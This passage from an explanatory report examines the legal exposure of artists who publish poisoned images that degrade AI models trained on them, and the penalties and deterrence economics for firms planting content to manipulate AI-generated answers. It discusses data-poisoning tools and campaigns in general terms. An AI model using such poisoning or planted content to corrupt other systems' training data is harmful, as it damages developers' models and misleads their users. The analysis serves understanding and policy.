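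### Whether poisoning one's own pictures is lawful

Artists face a different set of laws. Altering one's own work is ordinarily lawful, but no reported judgment seems to have decided whether an artist who publishes an altered picture commits an offence if it damages a model that someone else trains on it.

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who

- knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and
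- as a result intentionally causes damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer.

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A developer could argue that a poisoned picture is information, that the artist transmitted it by publishing it, and that a model which draws cats when asked for dogs has lost its integrity. To bring a civil claim, the developer would normally also need losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and retraining could easily cost more than that.

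The artist can respond that they never entered the developer's computer or sent anything to it. The developer's crawler requested the file, and the developer's staff chose to train on it. A court might also doubt that a model trained on an accurate copy of a published picture has suffered damage in the statute's sense. These arguments seem stronger than the developer's under the statute, but the law is not settled.

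This part of the Act applies only to intentional damage. A style cloak is easier to defend than a concept poison because it can leave the model useful for everything except one artist's style. Poison Fountain is the most exposed to liability of the three because its members say openly that they intend the damage.

British law could reach further. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers an unauthorised act in relation to a computer if the person knows it is unauthorised and intends to impair, or is reckless about impairing, a program or the reliability of data. It also covers causing another person to do such an act. A prosecutor would still have to show that publishing a picture was an unauthorised act in relation to the developer's computer, even though the developer's own crawler fetched it. The European Union's directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish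 serious interference with data if it is intentional and "without right", so the same dispute over authorisation could arise.

An artist who supplies altered pictures under a contract takes a greater risk. A developer that pays for usable training pictures and receives poisoned ones could sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, without relying on computer-misuse law. A client could do the same if an illustrator poisoned a commissioned picture without telling them. A hosting site's terms may also forbid uploads designed to harm other people's systems.

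### How an opt-out changes the artist's position

EU copyright law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't opted out. For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. An artist who hasn't opted out may therefore be poisoning the model of a developer whose copying is lawful. A developer that copies a picture despite an opt-out loses the protection of this exception and will find it harder to present itself as an innocent victim.

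American law has no equivalent opt-out. Whether a developer may train without permission depends on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. In June 2025 the judge in the authors' suit against Anthropic held that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A robots.txt file can still help show that the developer knew the artist objected. British copyright law exempts text and data analysis only for non-commercial research, so a commercial developer that copies pictures in Britain generally needs permission even if the artist has not objected.

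None of these laws expressly allows an artist to damage a model in response to infringement. An artist who has recorded a refusal and warned visitors that the pictures contain protective changes would probably be in a better legal position than one who kept the changes secret, because the developer could have avoided the harm.

### Which sellers a penalty can deter

The known penalties can be set against the desk maker's expected gain of $1,832 from a year of planted posts.

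| Loss if caught | Where the figure comes from | Chance of being caught that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $440 | Damages in Wuxi | No chance is high enough |
| $7,300 | Fine on each of two Chinese GEO firms | 25% |
| $14,700 | Payment ordered in Hangzhou | 12% |
| $30,000 | The desk maker's own estimate | 6% |
| $53,088 | Highest American penalty for one fake review | 3.5% |

At the legal maximum, shown in the last row, a firm that posted ten fake reviews would risk a penalty of over half a million dollars, and a one-in-250 chance of paying it would be enough to wipe out the profit. But the penalties in the Chinese cases were far below both what the law allowed and what the manipulation could earn.

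A known brand also risks its reputation. If a company with $100 million in yearly sales expected a planted campaign to bring in $100,000 in revenue, a 5 percent chance of losing 2 percent of a year's sales would cancel the expected gain. But the risk to reputation did not deter the 31 companies behind the summary buttons.

A disposable seller can't lose more than it has, so economists call it judgment-proof. If a firm selling supplements under a new name has $2,000 in its account, a fine of $50,000 deters it no more than a fine of $2,000. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 92 percent to cancel the desk maker's expected gain, and the owner could start again under another name. Raising fines beyond what such sellers have doesn't deter them any further, and many of the buyers in the Chinese trade are small or new brands.

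Authorities could achieve more by pursuing the vendors, who serve many clients, need a reputation to attract new ones and are harder to replace than a seller's throwaway account. Authorities in Beijing and Shenzhen have fined vendors, but at 50,000 yuan the fines were small enough to treat as a business expense. The promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced was at least as active on Bilibili after the June fine as before it.

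Heavier penalties for brands could encourage companies to frame their rivals. A company could plant crude praise for a rival and then report it, so that Google or a regulator punished the rival. J.C. Penney denied authorising the links that raised its ranking, and an innocent brand would say the same, so investigators need evidence of who paid. Requiring that evidence makes wrongful penalties less likely, but it also makes it harder to catch a guilty brand that used an intermediary.

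Enforcement can also come too late to affect training. A regulator can order a firm to delete its articles, and a search engine can drop them within hours, but neither step removes the text from copies that developers have already made. The Wuxi company deleted its articles before new rules on labelling AI content took effect, but any crawler that had visited earlier could have kept them. The 3,000 yuan in damages did not fund a search for the articles in anyone's training data.
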